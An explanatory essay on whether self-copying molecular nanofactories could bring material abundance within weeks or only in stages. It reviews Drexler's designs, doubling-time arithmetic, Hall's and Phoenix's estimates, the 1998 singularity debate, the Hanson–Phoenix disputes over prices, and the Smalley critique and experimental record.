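# Could a Technological Breakthrough Bring Abundance All at Once?

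## What it would mean for a technology to arrive all at once

Molecular nanotechnology, also called atomically precise manufacturing, is the proposed ability to build large products by placing molecules under programmed mechanical control. No such system exists, but since the 1980s writers have argued about what would follow if somebody built one. Some make the one-step claim that general material abundance would arrive within days or weeks of the breakthrough. Others hold a staged view, in which the effects would spread over a longer time because people would still have to decide what they want, design it, build the factories and the energy supply, and put the results to use.

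Suppose a laboratory announces on a Monday that it has a machine that can make anything, including a copy of itself. A week later it may have a roomful of machines, because every copy can make more copies. Any product that somebody already has complete instructions for is now cheap to make, at least in that room and while the raw material and electricity last. Very little has changed outside. Hospitals have the same equipment as before. Nobody has written the instructions for a better artificial hip, tried one in a patient, or settled which of ten thousand possible products the machines should make first. People on both sides of the debate could accept this account of the first week, but they disagree about how long the world outside the laboratory would stay mostly unchanged.

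### Assemblers and nanofactories

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed the machine in this story, the assembler, in *Engines of Creation* (1986). It would bond atoms or molecules into programmed patterns. In the book's anniversary edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0*, he contrasts this with bulk technology, which handles atoms in large groups and ranges from flint chips to silicon chips. Ordinary chemistry is also a bulk method, in which molecules drift about in a liquid and react when they happen to meet. An assembler would hold molecules and press them together at a chosen spot, and the pressing could supply the energy for a reaction that would not otherwise happen. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle call this process mechanosynthesis in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*.

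A nanofactory is a proposed factory, perhaps small enough for a desktop, that contains many molecular machines. Each would make a tiny part, and other machinery would join small parts into larger ones until the product was big enough to pick up. The factory could also make another nanofactory. People who disagree about speed assume, for the sake of argument, that somebody has already built one. Whether anyone can is a separate question.

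Drexler proposed something narrower than "a machine that can make anything." Freitas and Merkle point out that he wrote in 1986 that assemblers would not be able to build everything that could exist, and that his book uses the phrase "universal assembler" only in a section heading. The glossary in Nanotechnology Now's *Nanotechnology Press Kit* defines the assembler more broadly, as able to build virtually any molecular structure, but compares it to a computer-driven machine shop. That comparison seems right, because a machine shop can make almost any metal part but needs someone to give it a drawing first.

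Self-copying also has a condition. Foresight Institute's *Some terms used in discussing nanotechnology and other anticipated technologies* defines a replicator as something that can build copies of itself when it has raw materials and energy. Potatoes meet this definition, and MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* uses them as its example. A potato contains tens of thousands of genes and proteins and intricate molecular machinery, yet it sells for less than a dollar a pound because it can make more potatoes from soil, water, air and sunlight. An assembler that copied itself should be cheap for the same reason, and so should its products. This argument covers the cost of making things, but not how soon anyone would have the right things to make.

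### Four events that share one name

When people say that a technology has "arrived", they may have any of four events in mind.

| Event | What exists on that day | What may still be missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First demonstration | A device that has placed molecules as programmed, perhaps once | Speed, reliability, any useful product |
| Usable production system | A factory that turns instructions into sound products day after day | More than a handful of factories; designs for most goods |
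| Large output | Many factories, with the materials and power to run them | Buyers, permits, installers, a reason to want the goods |
| Changed way of life | People who live and work differently because of the products | Corrections, as users find the faults |

A demonstration is sudden almost by definition, because an experiment can fail for years and then work one afternoon. A mature technology can come much later. Zyvex Labs, a company in this field, describes mature molecular nanotechnology as manufacturing with arrays of billions of molecular machines, and expects it to be years away. Output could then grow rapidly if the factories copy themselves quickly and do not run short of inputs. The way people live might hardly change in that time, or it might already have begun to change, since investors and governments can act on an announcement before any product exists.

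The one-step claim requires the last three of these events to follow the first within weeks, so evidence that any one event would be quick supports it only slightly. Evidence that one would be slow counts against it more strongly, but only for the goods that the delay affects. If medical implants take years to test and roof tiles do not, the tiles can be abundant while the implants are still scarce.

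Foresight Institute's *Working with Nanotechnology* describes an imagined scene in which Desert Rose, a small business with molecular manufacturing equipment, responds to an earthquake to the south. Carl puts off his orders for video wallpaper and commemorative diamond baseballs and holds three of his production pools ready. Within minutes the Red Cross has sent the software for the emergency equipment, and Carl checks it before he starts the build. The scene is fiction written by enthusiasts, so it isn't evidence of how fast a real workshop would run, but it does show what they took for granted. Carl still has to choose which customers will wait, and he can build quickly because someone at the Red Cross had already done the slow work of figuring out what earthquake victims need and turning that into exact instructions.

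### The stages in between

In *The Platform*, a later essay on how AI could help people carry out large and complicated projects, Drexler divides that slow work into design, development, production, deployment and adaptation.

The first stage, design, as he describes it, begins when somebody states goals and the functions that would serve them. Designers then refine this informal description into a specification exact enough to design and test against, and use it to compare alternatives. In development, engineers alternate testing with redesign until a prototype fully works. In production, manufacturers make the physical goods, usually with specialised machinery that engineers worked out during development. Deployment covers distributing the goods, integrating them with what is already in place, and using them. In adaptation, people respond to the problems and openings for improvement that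 use has exposed.

The stages overlap, and Drexler calls their boundaries soft. Improvement also leads back to design, because it means exploring options and choosing among them. The result may be a small change to software or a full new round of development, production and deployment.

Drexler also notes that production systems are themselves products of this workflow. A nanofactory would have to go through design, development and the remaining steps before it could make anything, and each of its products would then have to go through them too. Breakthrough day, in the sense of the day a usable production system exists, therefore comes near the end of that system's workflow but near the beginning of the workflow for most of its products, unless someone has designed them in advance. Drexler's example of an existing fast machine also illustrates this dependence on design. A single continuous-motion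 assembly machine can put together more than 300 million units of a product in a year, but such machines are complex, and each can assemble only the product its engineers designed it for.

A programmable nanofactory would lift that last restriction. It would directly help mostly with production and with the prototypes that developers need. It would not by itself settle a town's argument about whether to replace its water system, or fit the new pipes under the streets. For the other stages, Drexler looks to AI systems that clarify fuzzy aims by talking with people, generate designs, run tests, handle transport and setup, and monitor how products perform. He expects the speed-up to come slowly at first and faster as AI becomes stronger and more general. In his account, humans continue to provide direction, so at least one task would still run at human speed.

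### What the two sides said in 1998

Much of this disagreement had already appeared in print by the late 1990s, in a debate about a broader claim. Vernor Vinge, a San Diego State University mathematician and science fiction writer, had popularised the word "singularity" for the point at which minds more intelligent than ours drive progress and our models of the future stop applying. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) thought the change might come "in the blink of an eye", with the post-human era following a month or two after the event, or possibly a day or two. He reasoned that natural selection has to test everything in the world, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by simulating possibilities in their heads. Minds that ran such simulations much faster would be as far ahead of us as we are of natural selection, and they might build still more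 intelligent successors on a shorter timescale.

Vinge thought superhuman intelligence was essential to this. Without it, he wrote in an aside, we would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". This is close to the staged view, even though it appears in the best-known statement of the fast view.

Five years later the economist Robin Hanson asked 34 people to criticise the idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and two weeks of open debate followed on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for technological optimists. Hanson (1998) collected the comments in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's comment is the most relevant to nanotechnology because he considered the case in which it arrives without superintelligence. He expected very fast progress by the standards of the day, but not a singularity. He thought that designing complex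 machines and medical instruments would pose huge problems, and that it would presumably take several years before nanotechnology made most things. He gave no calculation for the "several years", so the estimate is best read as an informed guess that design would be the slow stage.

Bostrom expected a staged arrival, but the length of the delay also depends on who does the designing. He thought that a superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly, and that nanotechnology would make it easy to build computers with more raw power than a brain. With such hardware, researchers might reach machine intelligence in perhaps as little as a few years, or they might copy outstanding human brains into computers and run them fast. He was openly unsure about this, since the software might prove very hard. But his guess for how soon machine intelligence might follow is about as long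 as his guess for the delay. If both are right, superintelligent designers could appear while human designers were still working through the backlog, and the rest of the delay would shrink or vanish.

Vinge agreed with Bostrom that nanotechnology alone would not produce a singularity. But where Bostrom foresaw rapid progress, Vinge thought that tools and design problems would grow so complex that overall progress would level off. He thought complexity might stall computing too. In a mailing-list post (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), he ranked a very sudden takeoff as the most likely future. The second most likely was that there would be no singularity because people would never learn to manage complexity in software.

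Max More, another philosopher and a leading Extropian, questioned why everything should change within hours, days or a few weeks of the first superhuman intelligence. He argued that even a very fast thinker would have to run experiments and wait for the results. It would also need money and the cooperation of slower people and firms, and would mostly have to work at their pace. As evidence, he noted that businesses had used computers for decades, but productivity gains had begun to show only in the few years before he wrote, as companies reorganised their work around them. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with change that was continuous but faster than anything people were used to.

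More allowed one exception, which is the case at issue here. He wrote that physical changes would take time unless full-blown nanotechnology and robotics appeared *before* the superintelligence. This exception removes only the wait for factories and construction. His points about money, cooperation and the reorganisation of firms would still apply in a world full of nanofactories, just as the office computers were slow to bring benefits even once they were on people's desks.

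Vinge replied to More that he still expected the transition to be extremely fast, but hoped it would be slow because that would be much safer. He addressed adoption more specifically in a reply to another commentator, Anders Sandberg. Owners of old infrastructure have often been reluctant to scrap it, but Vinge thought that new technologies would soon be so superior and so easy to install that people would have to adopt them even where they had invested enormous sums in the old ways. He spoke of "throw-away" infrastructure. This argument counts against More because it challenges the assumption that old investments slow change, but Vinge offered it as an intuition and gave no example.

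Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young advocate of building superintelligent AI, made the strongest claim. He wrote that singularities are "rapid and complete", but immediately limited this to their second stage. In the first stage, which could last a generation, the first greater-than-human minds disrupt history and progress speeds up. The second stage begins when someone has written an AI that can improve itself. Smarter intelligences then build even smarter ones, and because this loop runs in software, the whole process might take a fraction of a second.

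His reason is feedback between intelligence and the design of intelligence. A nanofactory has no such feedback, since it makes more nanofactories of the same kind until somebody designs a better one. Yudkowsky put the threat of war with nanotechnology in the slower first stage. He, Vinge and Bostrom agreed more than their tone suggests, because each traced the sudden part of the change to superhuman minds. None of them argued that a machine for making things would transform the world in a week with only human beings to direct it. Yudkowsky's fraction of a second is the time for rewriting software. He asserted that human civilisation would not survive what came next, but he did not say how long the physical changes would take.

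On the mailing list, the programmer Hal Finney suggested that laboratories might soon produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them. Some people would push ahead while others hung back, and he called the resulting strain "social shear". Hanson replied that growth had long worked this way. There had always been many more ideas than anyone could implement, and how fast people could absorb change had been one of the limits. He ended the exchange frustrated that Vinge would not elaborate on or defend his dramatic opinions about speed. He added that Drexler had privately expressed dramatic opinions about how fast change would be once nanotechnology came, but had never, to Hanson's knowledge, defended them in public.

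## How self-copying factories could produce sudden abundance

Drexler's books contain the physical half of an argument for very fast change. Molecular machines would work quickly because they are small. They would run on common chemicals and need no workers, so their products should be cheap. They could also build more of themselves, so prices might fall suddenly.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints Drexler's estimate, from *Engines of Creation*, of how fast a molecular machine could copy itself. He imagines an assembler of about a million atoms, with an arm a hundred atoms long. To copy itself, it would also need more arms, chemical processors, a simple computer and a device that reads instructions from a molecular tape. Drexler puts the whole system at under 150 million atoms, then assumes a billion to leave a wide margin. Working at a million atoms a second, it would copy itself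 in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Some natural processes are about as fast. A fast enzyme can process almost a million molecules a second, and bacteria in good conditions copy themselves in about the same time as Drexler's machine.

He then imagines one replicator in a bottle of chemicals. After ten hours and 36 doublings, the bottle holds more than 68 billion of them. If they are mostly carbon, they weigh little more than a milligram altogether, but a little over eight hours later they would weigh a ton.

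Drexler later gave up the idea of tiny free-floating replicators, writing in a 2006 letter in *Engines of Creation 2.0* that further study had shown them to be needlessly complex and that desktop factories would be simpler and more efficient. He had already worked out such a factory in *Nanosystems* (1992). It would weigh about a kilogram, take in small organic molecules, and make a one-kilogram product, about 20 centimetres across, in about an hour. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that the factory could copy itself in about an hour if it could make all of its own parts. The list of capabilities in *Nanosystems*, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy quotes, gives a looser limit, with production systems that can double the capital stock in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours).

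Drexler also writes in his letter that raw materials would be the main cost, and that industrial feedstocks sell for about a dollar a kilogram. At that price, a square metre of thin solar-electric sheet would cost about a cent, and a laptop with a billion processors about ten cents, before shipping and handling. The Foresight Institute expects the doubling time for capital across whole economies to fall to days or less, and thinks the first nanofactory could quickly lead to one in every home on the planet, "given the proper legal environment."

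### Why small machines produce more for their weight

A robot arm scaled down to a tenth of its length, in the same material, has a hundredth of the cross-section, so it can bear a hundredth of the force. But it weighs only a thousandth as much, so it can accelerate ten times as hard. Because it also has only a tenth as far to travel, its tip reaches the same top speed as the large arm's. The small arm therefore makes ten strokes in the time the large one makes one.

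An arm a tenth as long can move back and forth ten times as often, but each stroke moves a part with a thousandth of the mass, so the arm handles a hundredth as much material per second. A thousand of these arms weigh the same as the large arm and handle ten times as much. A machine's output per kilogram is therefore inversely proportional to its length. Drexler's assembler arm is about fifty million times shorter than a human arm, so by this rule it could move back and forth fifty million times as often. He assumed only a million strokes a second, which is like a human arm moving about once a minute.

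The factory also needs bigger machines to make products large enough to use. Drexler's has ten stages, in which larger and slower machines join larger and larger parts. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a simple version with cube-shaped assembly chambers. The full-size cube needs eight subassemblies in each cycle, which four half-size cubes deliver by working twice as fast. Adding another stage of double the size increases the factory's mass eightfold but its output only fourfold, so it takes twice as long to produce its own weight. Copying time thus grows as the cube root of mass. If a one-kilogram factory can copy itself in an hour, a one-ton version would need ten hours, while a thousand one-kilogram factories could produce the same ton in one hour.

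This also helps explain why nobody gets rich from self-copying machines of ordinary size. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* estimates that a modern machine shop would need months to a year to reproduce itself. A millionfold expansion takes 20 doublings, or something like 2 to 20 years, and by then the design may be obsolete. At 1,000 seconds per copy, the same expansion takes 20,000 seconds, which is about five and a half hours. (The book prints 200,000 seconds, apparently a slip.)

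Small size does not guarantee fast copying, though. Freitas and Merkle compared one of their own designs, the Merkle-Freitas assembler, with living things and found it would have to copy itself at least a thousand times faster to match them. They think other molecular machines could probably copy themselves ten or a hundred times faster than living things, but nobody has built one to check. According to Open Philanthropy, a review by the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speeds and error rates such systems would eventually reach. Everything below therefore depends on a copying time that has been calculated but never tested by experiment.

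### Fifty doublings

If a stock of factories has mass m and doubles every d, then after a time t its mass is

M = m × 2^(t/d)

where t/d is the number of doublings. Start with one kilogram, and take 10^15 kilograms as a round figure for the mass of everything humans have made. Since 2^50 is about 1.1 × 10^15, the factories need 50 doublings. At 10,000 seconds each, these take just under six days. At a week each they take 50 weeks, and at a year each, 50 years.

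The size of the target hardly matters. If the true mass of human-made things were ten times larger, the factories would need only three or four more doublings. The starting mass has an equally weak effect, though a very small start still adds many doublings. One of Drexler's billion-atom replicators would need about 55 to reach one kilogram, which is more than that kilogram would need to match the mass of everything humans have made. The doubling time, d, matters much more, because the total time is directly proportional to it. Two people who estimate six days and 50 years may disagree only about d.

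Tiny factories could not produce sudden abundance without copying themselves. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* calculates that one small fabricator placing a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to build a gram.

The formula also requires d to stay constant, which would be difficult. Half of the final mass appears in the last doubling, so in the six-day case the factories would have to take in some 500 billion tonnes of feedstock in under three hours. They would need transport to deliver it, energy to process it and a way to get rid of the waste heat. Every factory would also have to spend all its time making factories, because one that spent half its time making products for customers would take twice as long to copy itself. And somebody would need to have finished the designs for other products, since 10^15 kilograms of nanofactories would not amount to abundance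 on their own.

*E. coli* can double in 20 minutes, and a bacterium weighs roughly 10^-15 kilograms, so the formula implies that within about 33 hours a single cell's descendants could match the mass of everything humans have made. Bacteria have not done this in billions of years because they run out of food and room. Their example shows that a machine can have a very short copying time while its total mass barely grows, so copying time alone is a poor guide to how much of anything there will be. It does not show that nanofactories would stop at any particular size.

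### Rebuilding America in a week

Mature nanotechnology could replace the entire capital stock of the United States, meaning all its buildings, roads, factories and vehicles, in about a week, according to an estimate in *Where Is My Flying Car?* by the nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall. Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* (2022) reports that, by Hall's account, he and Robert Freitas reached this estimate independently, while a review by The Roots of Progress credits it to Hall alone. Another review, *Book Review*, cites page 62 of the book for the estimate and page 57 for the statement that a fairly conservative nanofactory design reproduces itself in an hour.

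If self-copying factories doubled their mass every hour, they could grow from one kilogram to the mass of everything human-made in the United States in about two days. This assumes that the United States has a tenth of the world's human-made mass, or 10^14 kilograms, which would take about 47 doublings to reach. For the growth to take a week, each doubling would have to take about three and a half hours.

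Hall (2024), in *Nanotechnology*, a primer for policymakers, uses a similar time. A nanofactory could make its own weight in product every hour, but growth needs more than nanofactories, so Hall allows four hours for each factory to make another factory, a human-sized robot and a good supply of building materials. The robots would then build transport systems and lay the power and communication lines that keep the factories supplied. He calculates that after a week there would be a billion well-equipped robots. Reaching a billion takes about 30 doublings, or five days at four hours each, so his estimate leaves some slack.

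Hall acknowledges one large assumption, that someone has already drawn up a blueprint for the entire development. The calculation also assumes that feedstock and power arrive as fast as the factories multiply, that robots can do all the construction unaided, and that new machines start work at once. To replace America, the robots would also have to find room for the new buildings while people still lived in the old ones.

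Elsewhere in the same primer, Hall warns that a faster motor does not speed up the whole industrial system, because other parts become bottlenecks. He suggests Moore's Law, under which computer chips double in power about every 18 months, as a more realistic guide because chip makers achieve that rate with existing technology. He then imagines the entire capital stock of the United States doubling at the same rate. That would be much slower than doubling in a week, but astonishingly fast compared with the world economy, which has been doubling about every 25 years.

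Freitas (2006) used slower assumptions in *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory*, which treats nanofactories as consumer goods. He assumed that a ten-kilogram machine would make one kilogram an hour, so it would need ten hours to produce its own weight. He also assumed that these machines would take 20 years to reach almost every household in a developed country. He thought manufacturers were unlikely to sell a machine that could copy itself, because their customers would have no reason to buy a second one. These assumptions are consistent with the one-week figure he helped produce, which describes what mature machines could do if nothing held them back.

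Works in Progress converts the estimate into dollars. If the capital stock is worth $80 trillion, replacing it every week amounts to a gross domestic product of about $4 quadrillion a year, some 160 times the present level. This calculation prices the new buildings and trucks as if they were as scarce as the old ones, so it measures physical output better than wealth. According to the article, people also probably wouldn't rebuild to the same specifications. The assumption that they would seems to me the weakest part of the estimate.

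An exact replica of America would leave Americans about as well off as before. To be much better off, they would need different things, which nobody has a blueprint for yet.

### Hanson's five scenarios

In *My Critique Of Drexler*, Hanson praises *Nanosystems* as a book in which little is likely to be very wrong. His doubts are about the step from cheap fabrication to a transformed economy, not about the engineering. In *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, he separates that step into five sets of assumptions, each of which adds to the one before.

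| Scenario | What it adds | What becomes cheaper or easier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic precision | Manufacturers can put some atoms where they want them | Particular products, such as small computers, sensors and perhaps medical implants |
| General plants | Factories that make many kinds of goods displace most specialised ones | Retooling and new designs, so products vary more and change faster |
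| Local production | Small general plants in or near homes do most manufacturing, almost without human help | Transport and factory labour |
| Over-capacity | Plants are so fast and cheap that they usually stand idle | Use of the plant itself |
| Self-reproduction | A local plant can copy itself in much less than a year | More plants |

Precise control of atoms does not by itself lead to general-purpose factories. Hanson compares such factories to general-purpose computers, which replaced most specialised signal processors even though the specialised devices were faster and used less energy. Computers replaced them because mass production made computers cheap and because writing a program was usually easier than designing a new device. General-purpose factories would need similar advantages, large enough to outweigh the time, energy and materials they wasted.

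Moving the plants into people's homes would remove most transport and labour costs, but households would still pay for energy, materials, waste disposal, plant rental, marketing, regulation and design. If the plants were also cheap enough to stand idle most of the time, as home computers do, the rental cost would nearly disappear. Goods would then be like software, with a high cost for the first copy and a low cost for the rest. Households could still face large bills. Hanson imagines firms selling a few "lifestyle packages" that cost most of a customer's income and include the right to make a wide range of clothes, furniture, food and cars.

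If plants cannot copy themselves, existing industry has to build each one. Their number can then grow only as fast as that industry can build them, which gives rivals time to notice and respond. A plant that copies itself removes this limit, which is why Hanson thinks self-reproduction could give a "large and sudden" cost advantage to the first company or military power that achieves it.

He says the size of the advantage depends on how expensive production was just beforehand. Its suddenness depends on the copying time, the leader's head start and the supply of designs that make use of the lower cost. Even a company whose factories double every day gains a sudden advantage only in the products it has designs for.

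### What free factories would do to prices

Hanson (2003) also offered some rough numbers in *Social Implications of Nanotech*, a message to the Extropians' mailing list. Manufacturing accounts for about 15% of the cost of most consumer goods. Physical capital makes up about a third of that, and labour and design make up the rest. If factories and their machines were free, a product that now costs $100 would therefore cost about $95, and if all of manufacturing were free, including labour and design, it would still cost about $85.

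In a point-by-point reply with the same title, Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, asked why Hanson had not counted savings on labour, transport, warehousing and late deliveries (Phoenix, 2003). A complicated product incurs these costs many times over, because its parts and their parts also have to be shipped and stored. Hanson replied that he had meant only the cost of physical capital. In a second reply two days later, Phoenix (2003) argued that this made little sense, because the savings depend on one another. If there is almost always an idle, up-to-date factory nearby, nobody needs to ship anything, and lower shipping costs in turn make it more worthwhile to keep factories idle.

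Phoenix is right that 5% is too low an estimate for the kind of factory he had in mind, but he gave no figure for the savings. By Hanson's shares, free manufacturing would cut the price of the $100 product by only $15. For the price to fall to $10, another $75 would have to come from shipping, storage, retailing, marketing and everything else outside the factory. Some of that $75 would surely be saved, but it is hard to say how much without knowing what the product is.

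Hanson and Phoenix also disagreed about whether factories would stand idle. Hanson pointed out that today's plants run near capacity, so their owners cannot treat extra output as almost free. Phoenix replied with a version of the doubling argument, in which a first factory smaller than a micron would have to double about 60 times to reach a cubic metre. At a month per doubling this would take five years, but he expected competitors to improve the design long before then. If they cut the whole process to a year, each doubling would take about six days. An owner who could expand that quickly would have little reason to run short of capacity. This seems plausible for the factories themselves, provided they have enough feedstock and power.

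Phoenix doubted that anyone would truck goods to a convenience store that had a nanofactory, because the store sells too many different things, in too small quantities, to justify a specialised machine for each. Hanson replied that people would still be making analogue computers if digital ones had been too inefficient at doing the same work. Phoenix agreed that digital computers were extremely inefficient at that work, but said they could also do things no analogue machine could, such as handle symbols. He expected nanofactories to win in the same way, by making products that nobody could make by other means.

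The most important disagreement was about whether ordinary general-purpose plants would become common before self-copying ones appeared. Hanson suggested that they might if self-copying plants were much harder to design, in which case the arrival of the first self-copying plant would change little. Phoenix called this a straw man. He argued that a molecular factory has to start out microscopic and can reach a useful size only by building larger versions of itself, so any molecular factory must be able to reproduce. He allowed that ordinary 3D printers might produce some of the same effects earlier, but doubted that they would soften the transition very much.

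Even so, Phoenix accepted Hanson's principle that the size of the shock depends on what came just before. He guessed that ordinary technological progress would lead to something equivalent to molecular manufacturing around 2050, give or take 15 years, and that by then it would not be a big deal. He thought it would be a very big deal if it came between 2010 and 2015 with a flood of products. Those years passed without a nanofactory. By his reasoning, a nanofactory that appeared now should cause a smaller shock if other kinds of manufacturing have improved since then.

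Phoenix wrote a paper on nanofactories partly to answer people who expected a trickle of products instead of a flood because design is difficult. He thought that even a trickle might matter a great deal, since computers are fairly simple products and worth a lot of design effort. He estimated that general-purpose manufacturing would follow the first molecular manufacturing by three months to, at a guess, ten years. Three months would be close to what the one-step claim requires, while ten years would suit most supporters of the staged view.

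### What would stay scarce

Freitas's household nanofactory gives some idea of how cheap goods might become. He assumed that the machine would cost $4,400 and last ten years, running half the time. It would make about 44,000 kilograms of goods, so its price would add ten cents to the cost of each kilogram. He estimated that 16 other kinds of charges, including licences, design fees, taxes, safety inspections and insurance, would add a total of at least 20 cents per kilogram. Goods would therefore cost at least about 30 cents a kilogram, even if materials and energy were free. He estimated that a family of four uses 1,600 kilograms of food and other non-durable goods a year, which would cost $480 at that minimum price. These figures rest on guesses about future taxes and fees, but they suggest that the family would spend most of its money on other things.

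Land would still be scarce. The factories would need little of it, and Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability* suggests putting them in out-of-the-way places where land is cheap, but it would be harder to move people there. A nanofactory might make an excellent house for very little money, but it could not make another plot in the middle of London, and buyers who saved money on the house could bid more for the plot.

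Services are less certain to become abundant, because a lesson or a night of nursing consists mostly of somebody's time, and cheaper equipment does not give a nurse more hours. Hall expects nanofactories to make robots that are as strong as people but weigh less than a pound without their batteries. If such robots could do the nursing, care might become abundant too, but that would depend on their software and on whether patients accepted them.

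Some things are scarce by definition. Only one family can have the best view in town, and only so many people can sit in the front row. Economists call these positional goods, because their value depends on having more or better than other people. More production cannot increase their supply, and richer buyers pay more for them.

Cheap goods can also fail to reach the people who need them. In an argument with Hanson about markets, Phoenix wrote that diarrhoea was the largest cause of infant death in Venezuela, although a few pennies' worth of salt and sugar in clean water, with very simple instructions, could generally prevent those deaths.

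## From a laboratory result to a first working nanofactory

The doubling times in the last section assume a working factory. Building the first one is a separate problem, and it would probably not happen in a single event. In 1989, researchers at IBM used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to spell out the company's initials in xenon atoms, moving them one at a time. Placing atoms this precisely sounds like the breakthrough in the one-step claim, but more than 35 years later, nobody has built a programmable molecular machine that can make its own parts.

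Engineers would fill this gap by bootstrapping, using each generation of tools to make the next until they got from a crude first device to a complete production system.

### Between one molecule and a factory

Suppose a team has managed, once, to put a pair of carbon atoms on a chosen spot. It would still have to do six things before it had a nanofactory:

1. Place atoms reliably. If each placement works 93% of the time, the team will get through 100 placements without a mistake about once in 1,400 attempts.
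2. Develop a toolkit of reactions. To build in diamond, the team has to strip hydrogen from the spot where the next carbon will go, add the carbon, and reload its tools.
3. Make parts that work as machinery, such as bearings that turn and motors that push.
4. Combine those parts into a device that can make all of its own parts.
5. Run enormous numbers of these devices at once, with power, instructions, feedstock and cooling for each, and spares for the ones that break.
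6. Join their tiny products into something big enough to use.

Each achievement would make the next one easier but wouldn't guarantee it. A team that could place atoms perfectly would still have to test whether its bearings turned. Of the six achievements, building a device that makes its own parts best deserves to be called the breakthrough, because from then on machines could be used to build more machines.

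### Phoenix's forty days

Chris Phoenix's *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* begins at that point. He assumed somebody already had a fabricator, a programmable device that can build things as complicated as itself and is about 200 nanometres across, a few hundred times narrower than a human hair. He based it loosely on an assembler Ralph Merkle had sketched, and acknowledged that nobody had a complete design for one. He thought present-day engineers could design the rest of the factory if they had the fabricator.

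The first fabricator would sit in a dry chamber, where carbon nanotubes would supply electricity and hollow glass needles would supply feedstock. It would build two copies of itself and fasten them side by side in a shared shell. That pair would build a device with twice its own capacity, and so on. After 12 doublings, a sheet of 4,096 fabricators would build a production module, a box about 16 thousandths of a millimetre wide containing a computer, some 13,000 fabricators and a set of tiny cranes. More than a third of the module's fabricators would be spares, because background radiation would destroy some of them. Another 44 doublings would give 18 trillion modules, enough for a tabletop factory.

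In the finished factory, each active fabricator makes one block about its own size, and cranes join the blocks eight at a time. After 19 rounds, the product is about ten centimetres across. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* estimates that the factory would weigh 10 kilograms or less without its coolant and might copy itself in as little as twelve hours.

Phoenix measured time in product cycles. One cycle is the time a fabricator needs to make one block.

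| Stage | Doublings | Product cycles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One fabricator to a sheet of 4,096 | 12 | 24 |
| The sheet builds a production module | none | 3 |
| One module to a full factory | 44 | at least 220 |

The total is at least 247 cycles, and Phoenix allowed 250 to 300. At three hours per cycle he got about 40 days.

The three-hour estimate is uncertain. Merkle had calculated that his assembler would need 28 hours to put together a billion atoms. Phoenix reached the lower figure by removing a feature of the control system that slowed it down tenfold, and called the result "plausible, though not defensible." The same programme would take most of a year with a 28-hour cycle, or about three days with the 15-minute cycle that Merkle thought might be possible.

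Debugging could matter more than any of this. The 40 days are a minimum that assumes every design works the first time, and Phoenix wrote that nobody could estimate the full time with any certainty. If finding faults added a week to each of the 56 doublings, the total would grow by more than a year. He expected debugging to go fairly quickly because the factory repeats a few simple designs at increasing sizes. This seems right for the later stages, where a crane twice as big does the same job as the one before. It is less convincing for the first few, when engineers would have to work out why a machine too small to see with an ordinary microscope had jammed.

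The blogger selenite0, in *(mad science)*, thought that Phoenix's basic design could work but would also need a lot of supporting infrastructure, and could not multiply as fast as Phoenix described. By Phoenix's own figures, that infrastructure might have to handle 200 kilowatts of heat from a factory making four kilograms in three hours, about as much as 80 electric kettles give off.

If somebody had a self-copying fabricator, a nanofactory might follow within weeks, or within a few years if debugging went badly. Most of the uncertainty about the date is about whether and when anyone could build the fabricator.

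### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called buckyballs, thought nobody could build a nanofactory. In 2001 he argued that a chemical reaction depends on about a dozen atoms around the place where the new bond forms. A machine would need many tiny fingers to control them all, and because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because the machine could not release an atom on command once it had bonded to a finger.

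Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. Enzymes join molecules precisely without them, he argued, and an assembler would likewise need only one reactive molecule at the end of a tool. In their published 2003 debate, Smalley objected that enzymes work in water and cannot make most of the materials that industry uses. Drexler answered that his machines would work dry, with a different chemistry. In Open Philanthropy's notes, *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), he complained that critics such as Smalley had treated his assembler as a machine meant to make anything.

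Drexler is more convincing on fat fingers, since that objection was aimed at a method he wasn't proposing. Stickiness is a real difficulty. A tool has to bond to its cargo, press it against the surface so that a second bond forms, and then pull away. The cargo stays on the surface only if its bond to the tool breaks first. When Merkle, Robert Freitas and colleagues simulated a tool that places a pair of carbon atoms on diamond, the placement failed four times out of five. In a later and more detailed simulation from the same research programme, it worked every time. The large difference between these results is a good reason to test the placement experimentally.

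The National Academy of Sciences review, which its National Research Council published in 2006, came to much the same view. It said nobody could yet tell which line of research would lead to such systems, and recommended funding experiments that would connect with the theory. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler calls these recommendations favourable and says they ran counter to the science politics of the time. They supported the research but didn't endorse his forecasts of what it would achieve.

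### What the experiments have shown

Freitas and Merkle had already organised a group, the Nanofactory Collaboration, to design and eventually build a factory from diamond-like materials. The group planned to have nanofactories on sale by 2030, but almost all the work it published was theoretical.

The one experimental team was led by Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who began as a critic. It spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurry images of the surface. Part of the trouble was keeping the microscope's tip in shape. On silicon, a researcher can restore a damaged tip by pushing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for this, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and move it back. The team then switched to silicon and made better progress. In 2023 Moriarty said nobody had yet used a scanning probe to assemble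 even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure.

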